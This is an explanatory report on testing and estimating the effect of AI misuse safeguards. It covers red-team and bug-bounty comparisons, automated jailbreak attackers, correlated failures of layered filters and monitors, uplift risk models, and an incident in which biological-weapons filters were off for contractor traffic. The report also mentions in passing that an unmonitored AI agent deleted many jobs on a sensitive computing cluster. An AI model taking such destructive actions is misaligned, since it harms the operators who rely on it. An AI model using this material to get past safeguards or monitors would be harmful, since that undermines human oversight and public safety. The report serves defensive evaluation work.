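### What each kind of tester can show

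| Testers | What they are well placed to find | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | Weaknesses that depend on knowing how the system works | May share the designers' blind spots |
| Outside firms | Weaknesses that specialists know from other developers' models | The developer usually sets the scope |
| Bug bounties | Unusual attacks that a small team wouldn't think of | Effort is uneven and hard to measure |
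| Government institutes | Differences between developers, tested by the same experts | Depends on developers' cooperation, with limited time |
| Automated attackers | Weaknesses that take a very large number of attempts to find | May be good only at certain kinds of attack |

Different testers often get different results when they attack the same model. Four private firms tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month before its release, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found. But the UK AI Security Institute broke the hacking safeguards in every round of its tests. If OpenAI had relied on the firms alone, it would have thought its safeguards were much stronger.

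Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that four private firms had found no jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searchers did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks on software, and the company added further protections against them. These searchers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The firms had more limited access, though it included feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. The two groups may also have applied different standards, because OpenAI doesn't say that the jailbreaks it found would have met the criteria it set for the firms.

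Outside specialists can also disagree with the developer about what a model should refuse. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on, using requests that SecureBio thought the model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. The 17% of requests that Astra should have refused but didn't got through without a jailbreak, so a red team that looked only for clever attacks would not have tried them. Some of the answers may have been harmless, since SecureBio has noted that answers in such tests vary in how much risk they pose.

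Government institutes can get access that few firms would. For an earlier test of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes and versions of its models without some of the usual protections, and let it switch off individual safeguards. The institute can also apply the same methods to several companies' models, which a company's own team can't do. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result could decline.

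Bounties are most useful before release, while there is still time to change the design. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a bounty that Anthropic ran in 2025 on filters it had not yet deployed. Participants who attack an unreleased system can't learn from what others have posted about it, so this kind of bounty tests how hard it is to find a first jailbreak, but not how quickly a jailbreak spreads afterwards.

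### Automated attackers against a bounty

In October 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of human and automated attacks on its biological weapons filters. It had run bounties on the filters between 20 April and 11 September, and then had an automated system try the same eight questions against the same three generations of filters. According to Anthropic, the automated system did better than the best human submission on 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and equalled it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months.

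This is strong evidence that automated attackers can now replace a bounty for some purposes, because they beat the best human result in almost every combination. The 24 combinations aren't independent trials, since they share eight questions and the filters are related, but the advantage is consistent across the eight questions.

Anthropic's short account leaves out several details an assessor would want. It says which answers scored better but not how good they were, so it is unclear whether the winning answers would have helped anyone build a weapon or were just somewhat better than unhelpful human ones. The comparison was made question by question, so it doesn't show whether any single attack worked on all eight questions. Anthropic also doesn't say how much computing power the system used or whether it could see more of how the filters worked than the bounty hunters could. The company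 has promised a longer post.

Other organisations have automated attackers too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The research organisation FAR.AI used its own toolkit to run the same attacks on several developers' models, which makes the comparison between them fair. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts and found no universal jailbreak in the two strongest models. This shows that those two models resist the kinds of attack in the toolkit, but not that nobody can break them.

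Tests with an automated attacker can also be misleading if developers trained the model to resist that same attacker. OpenAI tried to avoid this with Astra by using a fixed set of attacks that automated systems had written to beat its earlier models. Half came from an attacker not used in Astra's training. Without its filters, Astra refused 97.3% of the attacks on high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap overstates the improvement, because the attackers wrote the prompts to work on models like Sol. A fairer test would also let the attackers adapt to Astra. OpenAI did this in a separate test over several turns of conversation, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

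Automation also makes estimates in hours harder to interpret. If a machine can match months of bounty results in two days, an estimate that attackers need 500 hours is reassuring only if they lack such a machine. Computing time is an alternative measure. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. For Astra, it reported 200,000 hours for one part of the work, excluding the computing that the attackers used. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers achieve more with the same computing time, so the lower figure doesn't mean that it tested Astra less thoroughly.

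### Why the layers need testing together

Most developers protect a model with several layers, so that one can catch what another misses. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the miss rates is reliable only if the layers' misses are independent. Suppose Heron has refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers, and each misses 10% of harmful requests (all figures in this example are invented). If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful requests would get past all three, which is 10 in every 10,000.

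Suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses have a shared cause. For example, the developer may have left a dangerous subject off its list of forbidden topics, so nobody trained any of the layers to recognise it. These requests make up 2% of the total (a fifth of 10%), and they get past all three layers. Each layer misses another 8% for unrelated reasons, and all three miss the same request by chance in 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.05%, of cases. About 2.05% of requests therefore get through, roughly twenty times as many as before. Each layer still misses 10%, so testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases.

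In general, if each of n layers misses a share m of harmful requests and a share β of those misses has a common cause, the share that gets through is about βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ. With m at 10%, the number of requests that get through out of 10,000 is:

| Number of layers | No shared cause | A tenth of misses shared | A fifth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 181 | 264 |
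| 3 | 10 | 107 | 205 |
| 4 | 1 | 101 | 200 |

If a fifth of the requests that each layer misses also get past all the others, adding a fourth layer stops only about five more requests, while halving that shared fifth stops nearly a hundred. A developer with three similar filters should therefore work on making them different before adding another.

OpenAI's figures for the system that monitored GPT-5.6 suggest that shared misses are common in practice. The company reports how many harmful cases the monitor caught from users' prompts, from the model's answers, and overall. The overall figure is higher than the other two, so it presumably counts a case as caught if the monitor flagged either part. Converted into misses, the figures are:

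| Subject | Missed in the prompt | Missed in the answer | Missed overall | Expected overall if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Hacking | 25.1% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

In both subjects, about four times as many cases got past the monitor as would have if its two checks had failed independently. For hacking, checking the prompt as well as the answer lowered the miss rate by less than one percentage point. This isn't very surprising, since the same monitor made both checks and OpenAI had deliberately filled the test set with difficult cases. Anyone who treated the checks as two separate layers and multiplied their miss rates would have overestimated the protection.

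### Fault trees and common causes

Bell Telephone Laboratories developed a method for this problem, the fault tree, in the early 1960s while studying the launch system of the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with the accident and works backwards through the failures that could produce it. An "and" gate joins failures that must all happen to cause the accident, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. An "or" gate joins failures when any one of them is enough. In a tree for Heron, the failures of the three layers would meet at an "and" gate. A stolen login that avoids the filters would enter through an "or" gate, since it gives the attacker another route.

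Multiplying failure probabilities at an "and" gate gives very small numbers, which nuclear engineers learned to distrust. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around some cables. Several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up had cables running through the same space, so the fire damaged those cables and disabled the systems together, including the emergency cooling of one reactor.

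In the 1970s, nuclear engineers began to include such common causes in their calculations. In the simplest method, the analyst assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures will also disable its backups. This share, called the beta factor, is the β in the formula above. Engineers estimate it from operating records and try to reduce it by putting backups in separate rooms, giving them separate power supplies or buying them from different manufacturers. Similarly, OpenAI trains its models' refusals in biology separately from its filters, with the stated aim of making their failures less correlated.

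The analogy is limited because an attacker, unlike a fire, searches for a weakness that all the layers share. A universal jailbreak that gets past the whole system exploits such a weakness. A determined attacker can use it every time, so a beta factor estimated from ordinary harmful requests will be too low for that attacker. Calculations from separate tests of the layers therefore can't replace an attempt to break the complete system.

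Separate tests are still worth doing, because they show which layer to repair. In the combined test, the developer should run every layer on every attack, even after one layer has blocked it, and record each result. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether the remaining layers would have caught the attack, or estimate how often different layers miss the same attacks. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a combined test can expose faults that arise between parts that each work properly, like the software fault that let some text through after Anthropic's prototype filter had flagged it. It suggests that developers could also look for such faults with system-theoretic process analysis, a safety engineering method that examines how the parts of a system interact, although this is not yet common practice for AI.

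## Estimating the risk that remains

Red-teaming can measure how many hours Heron's safeguards delay an attacker, but not how many attacks that delay would prevent. That depends on how long attackers keep trying, how much Heron helps them once they get through, and what other models they could use instead. The developer therefore has to combine the red team's results with other evidence and a good deal of judgement.

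### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues propose a formula for this step, which they call an uplift model. Uplift is how much an AI model raises people's chance of causing harm compared with not having it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped to develop the formula. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as the link between safeguards' test results and the overall risk, which would let a developer decide in advance what result is good enough. The formula has seven inputs:

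| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of misuse attempts per year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt, in deaths or money | Threat experts |
| f(t) | How the time t that people invest in an attempt is distributed | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no AI assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the assistant but no safeguards | Threat experts, using capability tests |
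| Q | Dangerous requests a person makes per month to the unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time a person needs to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red-teaming |

The yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

> R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over people who give up early and people who persist. The uplift from the safeguarded assistant is the difference between two such risks, U = R_post − R_none.

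To get R_post, the developer needs p_post(t), the chance of success with the guarded assistant. Nobody can observe this directly, so the formula derives it from the red team's results:

> p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Making r requests takes r/Q months with the unguarded assistant and E(r) months longer with safeguards. If two months with unguarded Heron would give someone a 2% chance of success and evading the safeguards takes an extra month, that person has a 2% chance after three months with the safeguards in place. In this model, safeguards never block anyone outright, but they slow attackers down, and some give up.

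The paper has a misprint in equation 2, which should give the risk with no assistant. By the paper's definitions, the equation should contain p_none(t) instead of p_pre(t), the curve for the unguarded assistant. Anyone who used the equation as printed would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one and find an uplift of zero or less, however weak the safeguards were.

### A worked example

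All the figures in this example are invented. People make 100 attempts a year to misuse Heron. Half the attempts take one month of work, 30% take three months and 20% take six, so the average is 2.6 months. Each month of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without AI, and one point with unguarded Heron. The expected number of successes a year is therefore 100 × 2.6 × 0.1%, or 0.26, without AI, and 2.6 with unguarded Heron.

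| Situation | Expected successes per year | Of which Heron adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.26 | – |
| Heron without safeguards | 2.6 | 2.34 |
| Evasion doubles the time needed | 1.3 | 1.04 |
| Evasion costs one month, once | 1.65 | 1.39 |
| Someone shares a working jailbreak freely | 2.6 | 2.34 |

If evasion doubles the time needed, everyone gets half as much done and the number of successes halves. If it causes a one-time delay of one month, the three-month attackers have two useful months left and the six-month attackers have five, which gives 1.6 successes. The 50 people who spend only one month get no help from Heron, but they add another 0.05 successes if they work without AI instead. The published formula leaves these people out because it assigns no chance of success to anyone who is still trying to get past the safeguards.

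Doubling the time removes half of all successes but 56% of the successes that Heron adds. Either figure could serve as e, the share of the risk that safeguards remove, so a developer should state which one it reports.

The example also helps interpret red-team results measured in hours. A month of full-time work is about 173 hours. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 comparison, an expert needed just over seven hours to break into the better-defended of two systems. If every attacker had to spend seven hours once, expected successes would fall only from 2.6 to 2.56. If a novice needed ten times as long, expected successes would fall to about 2.2. To cancel Heron's uplift completely, the safeguards would have to make the work ten times slower or add 5.4 months at the start.

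Attackers' patience matters as much as the delay. If every attacker spent one month, a one-month delay would remove all of Heron's uplift. If every attacker spent six months, the same delay would only cut successes from 6 to 5. The developer can measure the delay but has to rely on experts' judgement to estimate patience.

### Adding the time that bans cost

E(r) also includes the time lost to account bans, estimated from Clymer and colleagues' separate test of how hard it is to get a new account. Experts adjust the result for methods that testers can't legally use, such as buying a stolen identity. The developer can reuse the estimate as long as the identity checks stay the same.

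Bans are important because they can keep taking up an attacker's time after the attacker has found a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker with a jailbreak is banned four times for every month (173 hours) of work, and each new account takes 20 hours to obtain. The attacker then needs 253 hours to do a month of work, and expected successes fall from 2.6 to about 1.8. But Heron's chat app asks only for an email address. If a new account takes five minutes, the four bans add only 20 minutes, and expected successes stay at 2.6.

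### Which way the assumptions err

The model depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false but argue that developers can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | A capable model lets someone succeed in days | Too low |
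| The number of attempts is fixed and evenly spread over the year | Easy help attracts more people, or strict safeguards put people off | Too low, or too high |
| Attempts are independent | People share jailbreaks and learn from each other | Too low |
| AI affects risk only through the time needed | AI also makes attacks more damaging, or fear of the police deters users | Too low, or too high |
| People make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | People find the best-guarded answers elsewhere | Too low |
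| People make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | Someone with a jailbreak asks everything before the developer fixes it | Too low |

Most of these failures make the remaining risk look smaller than it is. Sharing is probably the most serious, since it can undo the whole effect of the safeguards, as in the last row of the example. Dependence between attempts matters because one person's discovery can reduce E(r) for everyone else, though dependence by itself doesn't change the expected number of successes.

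Making an assumption conservative can be difficult. Clymer and colleagues advise developers to choose a high number of requests per day, Q. This is cautious in tests of how quickly the developer fixes jailbreaks, because testers then get more out of each jailbreak. But in the formula, a higher Q means attackers have to get more requests past the safeguards for each month of work, which makes the safeguards look stronger.

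Cautious estimates also compound when they are multiplied together. If a developer doubles its best estimate for each of five inputs and multiplies them, the result is 32 times what its best estimates would give. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this cautious could end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

The model suits projects that need help over weeks or months. The paper also uses it to simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards, but leaves open how to treat harm that takes only a few requests. The model can include defences outside the AI system, such as screening DNA orders, because these lower the chance that a project succeeds or the damage it does. A developer could therefore use it to compare the effect of a better filter with that of better screening.

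### Asking experts for the answer

Researchers can also ask people to forecast the risk directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028 under various conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers:

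| Condition | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks, closed weights and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

At face value, the measures in the last row remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 89%. But the 0.4% reflects both AI safeguards and DNA screening, which could stop someone who had got past every filter, so the 89% doesn't measure how well the safeguards work on their own. The experts also had to assume that companies had put protection against jailbreaks in place, so their answers aren't evidence that any particular filter works. Subtracting one median from another is also only a rough guide, since different people may have given the middle answers.

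Later events showed forecasting errors in both directions. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. However, when researchers tested whether AI helped beginners in a real laboratory, it helped less than forecasters had expected.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe that trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in mid-2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet. The other could also use language models, some of them with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results came in, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

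| Group | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with language models, compared with 16% among the superforecasters. About five people in one group and four in the other succeeded, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The trial also used models that are now well over a year old, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

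The forecasters disagreed much more about the risk of an epidemic. Their median was again 0.3% a year, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Among those who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the range narrowed. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of people without it. Their median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory only about doubled their estimate of the risk. A developer that treats laboratory uplift as uplift in actual harm may therefore overestimate how much its model adds to the risk.

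### Building the estimate from steps

A forecast of the overall risk doesn't show why people disagree. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, therefore split the risk from people working alone or in very small groups into six estimates:

- how many people there are of each type, such as science graduates
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
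- what share of those would get past other obstacles, such as detection
- how many would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to start an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%). The estimate rises to about 1% (0.15% to 13%) if AI can guide an extra 10% of science graduates through making a virus as complex as influenza and also help them plan an attack. In this scenario, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, largely because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained laboratory biologists.

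Righetti also assumed that science graduates would become twice as likely to make an attempt, because more people might try if they knew that AI improved their chances. The uplift model omits this effect because it holds the number of attempts fixed. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and gave their own, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. They had read Righetti's draft first, so his numbers may have contributed to the agreement. The figures describe the risk before safeguards, so a developer would still need separate evidence of how much its safeguards reduce it.

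For hacking, there are far more past attacks to learn from. In an early exercise, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), eleven experts estimated that the AI models of the time would raise the chance of successfully developing and deploying malware by 5–10%.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended this approach to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The researchers estimated the chance of success by dividing an attack into steps and multiplying together the chances of completing each step, given success in the one before.

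They then linked these factors to two hacking benchmarks. For a ransomware attack on a smaller business, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. This took too long to repeat for every attack, so for the other eight they used a language model to simulate five different experts, and a human specialist looked for implausible values.

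In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI available in late 2025 raised expected losses. It appeared to lower them for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute these decreases partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates had. Human experts assessed only one of the nine attacks, and they expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The results for the other eight may therefore be too low, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

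None of the nine risk models includes safeguards, so they give the same result for a well-guarded AI as for one with no safeguards. The researchers assumed that attackers had unrestricted use of the AI, because determined people could still jailbreak even leading AI models. They suggest adding the probability that an attacker gains such access. Suppose that AI would raise yearly losses from $100 million to $250 million and that 30% of attackers get past the safeguards (invented figures). Expected losses would be the original $100 million plus 30% of the extra $150 million, or $145 million. The 30% applies only to the increase, because attackers who can't use the AI would carry on as before.

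In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the harm from AI by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The number is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. They chose these values as illustrations and acknowledge that this part of their model has the weakest evidence. A developer with audited measurements of its safeguards could use those instead.

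### When attackers can switch to another model

The calculations so far assume that someone who can't get help from Heron has to manage without AI. Suppose another company has released Kestrel, an invented model that has no safeguards and adds 0.8 percentage points a month to the chance of success. With the same 100 attempts, Kestrel alone would lead to 2.08 successes a year.

If Heron had no safeguards, attackers would choose it and succeed 2.6 times a year. Safeguards that double the time needed reduce Heron's help to 0.5 points a month, so attackers switch to Kestrel and succeed 2.08 times a year. Heron's safeguards therefore avert 0.52 successes a year, compared with 1.3 when attackers had no alternative. They would avert none if Kestrel were as helpful as Heron is without safeguards.

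This is the reasoning behind marginal risk, which counts only what a model adds to existing dangers. Real attackers won't all switch, because some won't know about Kestrel or won't have the computers to run it. If only half of them switched, there would be 1.69 successes and Heron's safeguards would avert 0.91. Some attackers may also use both models together, which this calculation ignores.

One company's safeguards also affect how much another's reduce risk. If Kestrel's developer adds safeguards that double the time attackers need, they return to Heron and successes fall from 2.08 to 1.3. Had Heron been unguarded, the same safeguards on Kestrel would not have reduced successes, because all the attackers would already be using Heron. Anterola and colleagues call this a coordination problem, and cite statements by Anthropic and Google DeepMind that reducing the overall risk depends on what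 other developers do.

The objection to relying on marginal risk is that the baseline changes as new models are released. With Kestrel available and unguarded, the guarded Heron adds no successes, so Heron's developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. Kestrel's developer could say the same if an equally helpful model already existed. Yet AI would still be responsible for about 1.8 of the 2.08 successes a year. Similarly, if each new model raises the risk from available models by 10%, no single release looks alarming, but after 24 releases the risk is almost ten times as high.

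A fixed baseline avoids this drift. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report uses one, comparing against the tools of 2023. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people who have AI with people who have conventional tools, such as search engines and ordinary software. It defines uplift as the first group's performance divided by the second's, which for unguarded Heron is 10. The ratio would stay at 10 however many similar models other companies released. But it doesn't measure the size of the danger, since an increase from one chance in a million to ten in a million also gives a ratio of 10.

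A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it attributes to a developer harm that withholding its model wouldn't prevent. Marginal risk better shows what a release would change today, but if a developer reports only marginal risk, nobody is responsible for the total. The developer should therefore publish both figures and name the alternative models it used for comparison, which need to be as capable as its own. Because the best open models lag some months behind closed ones in hacking, safeguards on a new frontier model can at least delay attackers' access to its newest abilities.

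### Uncertain numbers or qualitative judgement

Researchers have not agreed on a method for estimating the remaining risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They note that the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, although experts don't agree on what that is. Nuclear engineers' methods assume that analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose model.

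Developers' frameworks contain few numbers, and those mostly concern abilities or harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists several, including a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks (the AI company Magic) and 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (xAI). OpenAI's first framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity in key hacking tasks, but the company later removed this figure. None of these numbers is a target for how much of the risk safeguards must remove.

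There are good reasons to be wary of numerical estimates of this risk. Righetti's upper estimate of 13% a year is more than 80 times the lower one, and readers may remember only the 1% in between. Righetti also notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have used similar models and reached very different conclusions. Much of the literature on terrorism recommends "semi-quantitative" analysis, which combines simple calculations with a discussion of what they leave out. Quantifying confidence in a whole argument is even harder, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found when it applied an established assurance method to the claim that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks.

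Qualitative judgements are just as uncertain, but the uncertainty is easier to miss. Two reviewers may both accept Anthropic's phrase "significant obstacles" while one imagines a tenth of attackers getting through and the other imagines half. When Righetti's reviewers gave ranges for each step, some of the ranges didn't overlap, which shows where further research would help most.

Numerical estimates are also more reliable for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the uplift model, a and D multiply the risk equally with and without safeguards. In the worked example, safeguards that double the time needed halve the successes whether people make 10 attempts a year or 1,000. A developer can therefore compare two filters without knowing how many terrorists there are. It does need an estimate of that number to judge the remaining risk, because a halved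 risk may still be too high.

The evidence on biological misuse is so limited that researchers disagree about whether to quantify the risk. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not support a quantitative limit, whereas Righetti published an estimate with a very wide range. The wide range is more useful, provided nobody uses its midpoint to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose a government would tolerate a risk of 0.5% a year. Righetti's range for the more dangerous scenario includes 0.5%, so the calculation can't settle whether the risk is tolerable, and someone has to make that judgement.

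As a compromise, developers can place each risk in a broad band and record the assumptions behind it, as in one of the methods that Jackson and colleagues review. They can also vary one input at a time to see which affects the estimate most. In the Heron example, a one-month delay gives 1.65 expected successes if every attacker has to find a jailbreak alone, and 2.6 if someone publishes one that works. Heron's developer would therefore learn more by studying how quickly jailbreaks spread than by measuring the delay to the nearest hour.

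## Checking that the safeguards work in use

The estimates of Heron's remaining risk assume that its safeguards work as well for real users as they did in testing. Tests before release can't establish that, because testers attack one version of the system through the routes the developer gives them. After release, engineers may fail to apply a filter to some traffic or switch it off by mistake. Updates can weaken the filter, and attackers can find jailbreaks that the testers missed. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic warned that the effectiveness of its safeguards "may shift dynamically". It planned to keep checking them through monitoring, its bug bounty and threat intelligence (research into what attackers are doing).

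Even a short lapse can undo much of a strong safeguard's benefit. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attempts at misuse but is off for one month of the year. If people make the same number of attempts every month, the share that gets through over the year rises from 5% to about 13%. It rises further if attackers notice the lapse and make more attempts while the filter is off.

### Eleven months of unfiltered contractor traffic

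In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a much longer lapse. In May 2025, the company had first released a model with filters that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

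The cause was a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious requests. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. The company believes that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Anthropic's 2025 policy required equivalent controls for users whom it exempted from the filters. The contractors were in effect exempt, but apparently by accident, so they did not get those controls.

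Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains how Anthropic found the gap. An outside tip in April 2026 concerned a separate incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic contained that incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

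To find out whether anyone had exploited the eleven-month gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything that people had typed during the period and that the company still held. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
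| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve harmless or harmful ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. Most of the conversations were short, and the company believes an attacker would need repeated help over weeks.

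The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this evidence, because Anthropic thinks an attacker could have hidden in a red-teaming job. If the 30 transcripts were a random sample of the 378, finding nothing concerning in them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 35 concerning ones in the whole group. Reading the rest might not have shown whether an attacker was present either, since a genuine red-teamer and an attacker posing as one would send similar requests. The review also depended on Sonnet 5's recall, which neither account reports.

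Anthropic published its previous risk report in February 2026, while the filters were still off. It now acknowledges that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has changed that report's risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Raising the rating is reasonable even without evidence of harm, because leaving the filters off increased the risk whether or not anyone took advantage of it.

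The discovery also made Anthropic less confident about the rest of its safeguards, and it wrote of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Two other failures in the same report support that view. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), discusses filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of the training data. Engineers had misconfigured them, and nobody noticed for several generations of models, until staff investigated worrying behaviour in a recent one. In the other case, according to ai.rud.is, an unmonitored AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. In both cases people noticed the consequences before they noticed the missing safeguard. A missing filter for biological weapons might have no visible consequences until someone carried out an attack.

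### Finding every route and testing it

A developer can check only the routes it knows about, so it needs a list of every way to reach the model. Heron's safeguards plan had columns for the chat app, business customers, vetted laboratories and staff. If its developer also paid contractors to rate answers, their traffic would need its own column, because an entry labelled only "internal traffic" could hide the fact that 50,000 outsiders were using the model.

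People who forget to install a filter on a route also tend to leave that route out of the inventory. The developer should therefore compare the inventory with an independent record, such as the total amount of text its servers generate. If the servers produced 10 billion words in a day and the listed routes account for 9.9 billion, the developer has to trace the other 100 million. This comparison will not reveal a route listed under the wrong name, or a stolen copy of the model running elsewhere.

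The developer can then test every route with planted requests that the filter should block. Software sends them several times a day and checks that the filter blocked each one and that a record reached the reviewers. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a single planted request could have exposed both faults on the first day.

Planted requests can miss a fault that affects only some accounts. If 1% of the accounts on a route have the wrong setting, a check from 20 randomly chosen accounts has only an 18% chance of including one of them. The test accounts may also have settings that ordinary accounts don't. Because the filter is already set up to catch the planted requests, blocking them shows that it is running but not that it would catch a new jailbreak.

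### Logs that show what the filter did not see

The share of answered requests that have a filter decision on record is a better measure of a filter's coverage than its uptime, the share of the time it is running. Engineers often log uptime, but it can be misleading because a filter can run perfectly while some traffic bypasses it.

The developer needs to measure coverage for each route. Anthropic's contractors generated about 400,000 exchanges a day on average. If a developer handled 100 million exchanges a day in total (an invented figure) and its safeguards missed a contractor route of that size, overall coverage would still be 99.6%. That figure would worry few people, even though none of the contractors' exchanges would be covered.

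Too few alarms can also be a warning sign. A filter that wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless requests would have raised about 66,000 false alarms over 133 million exchanges. A busy route with no alarms, especially one used by red-teamers, probably has a broken filter or log.

Logs still can't show whether the filter's decisions are right. If the filter gets worse at recognising dangerous requests, the logs will be just as complete, but more of the decisions in them will be wrong.

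### Reviewing requests that the filter let through

To find harmful requests that the filter missed, the developer has to look at the requests that passed. There are too many to read, so the developer takes a sample and usually has another model review it first. Sampling at a low rate can catch a fault that affects many conversations, but it will often miss a single attacker.

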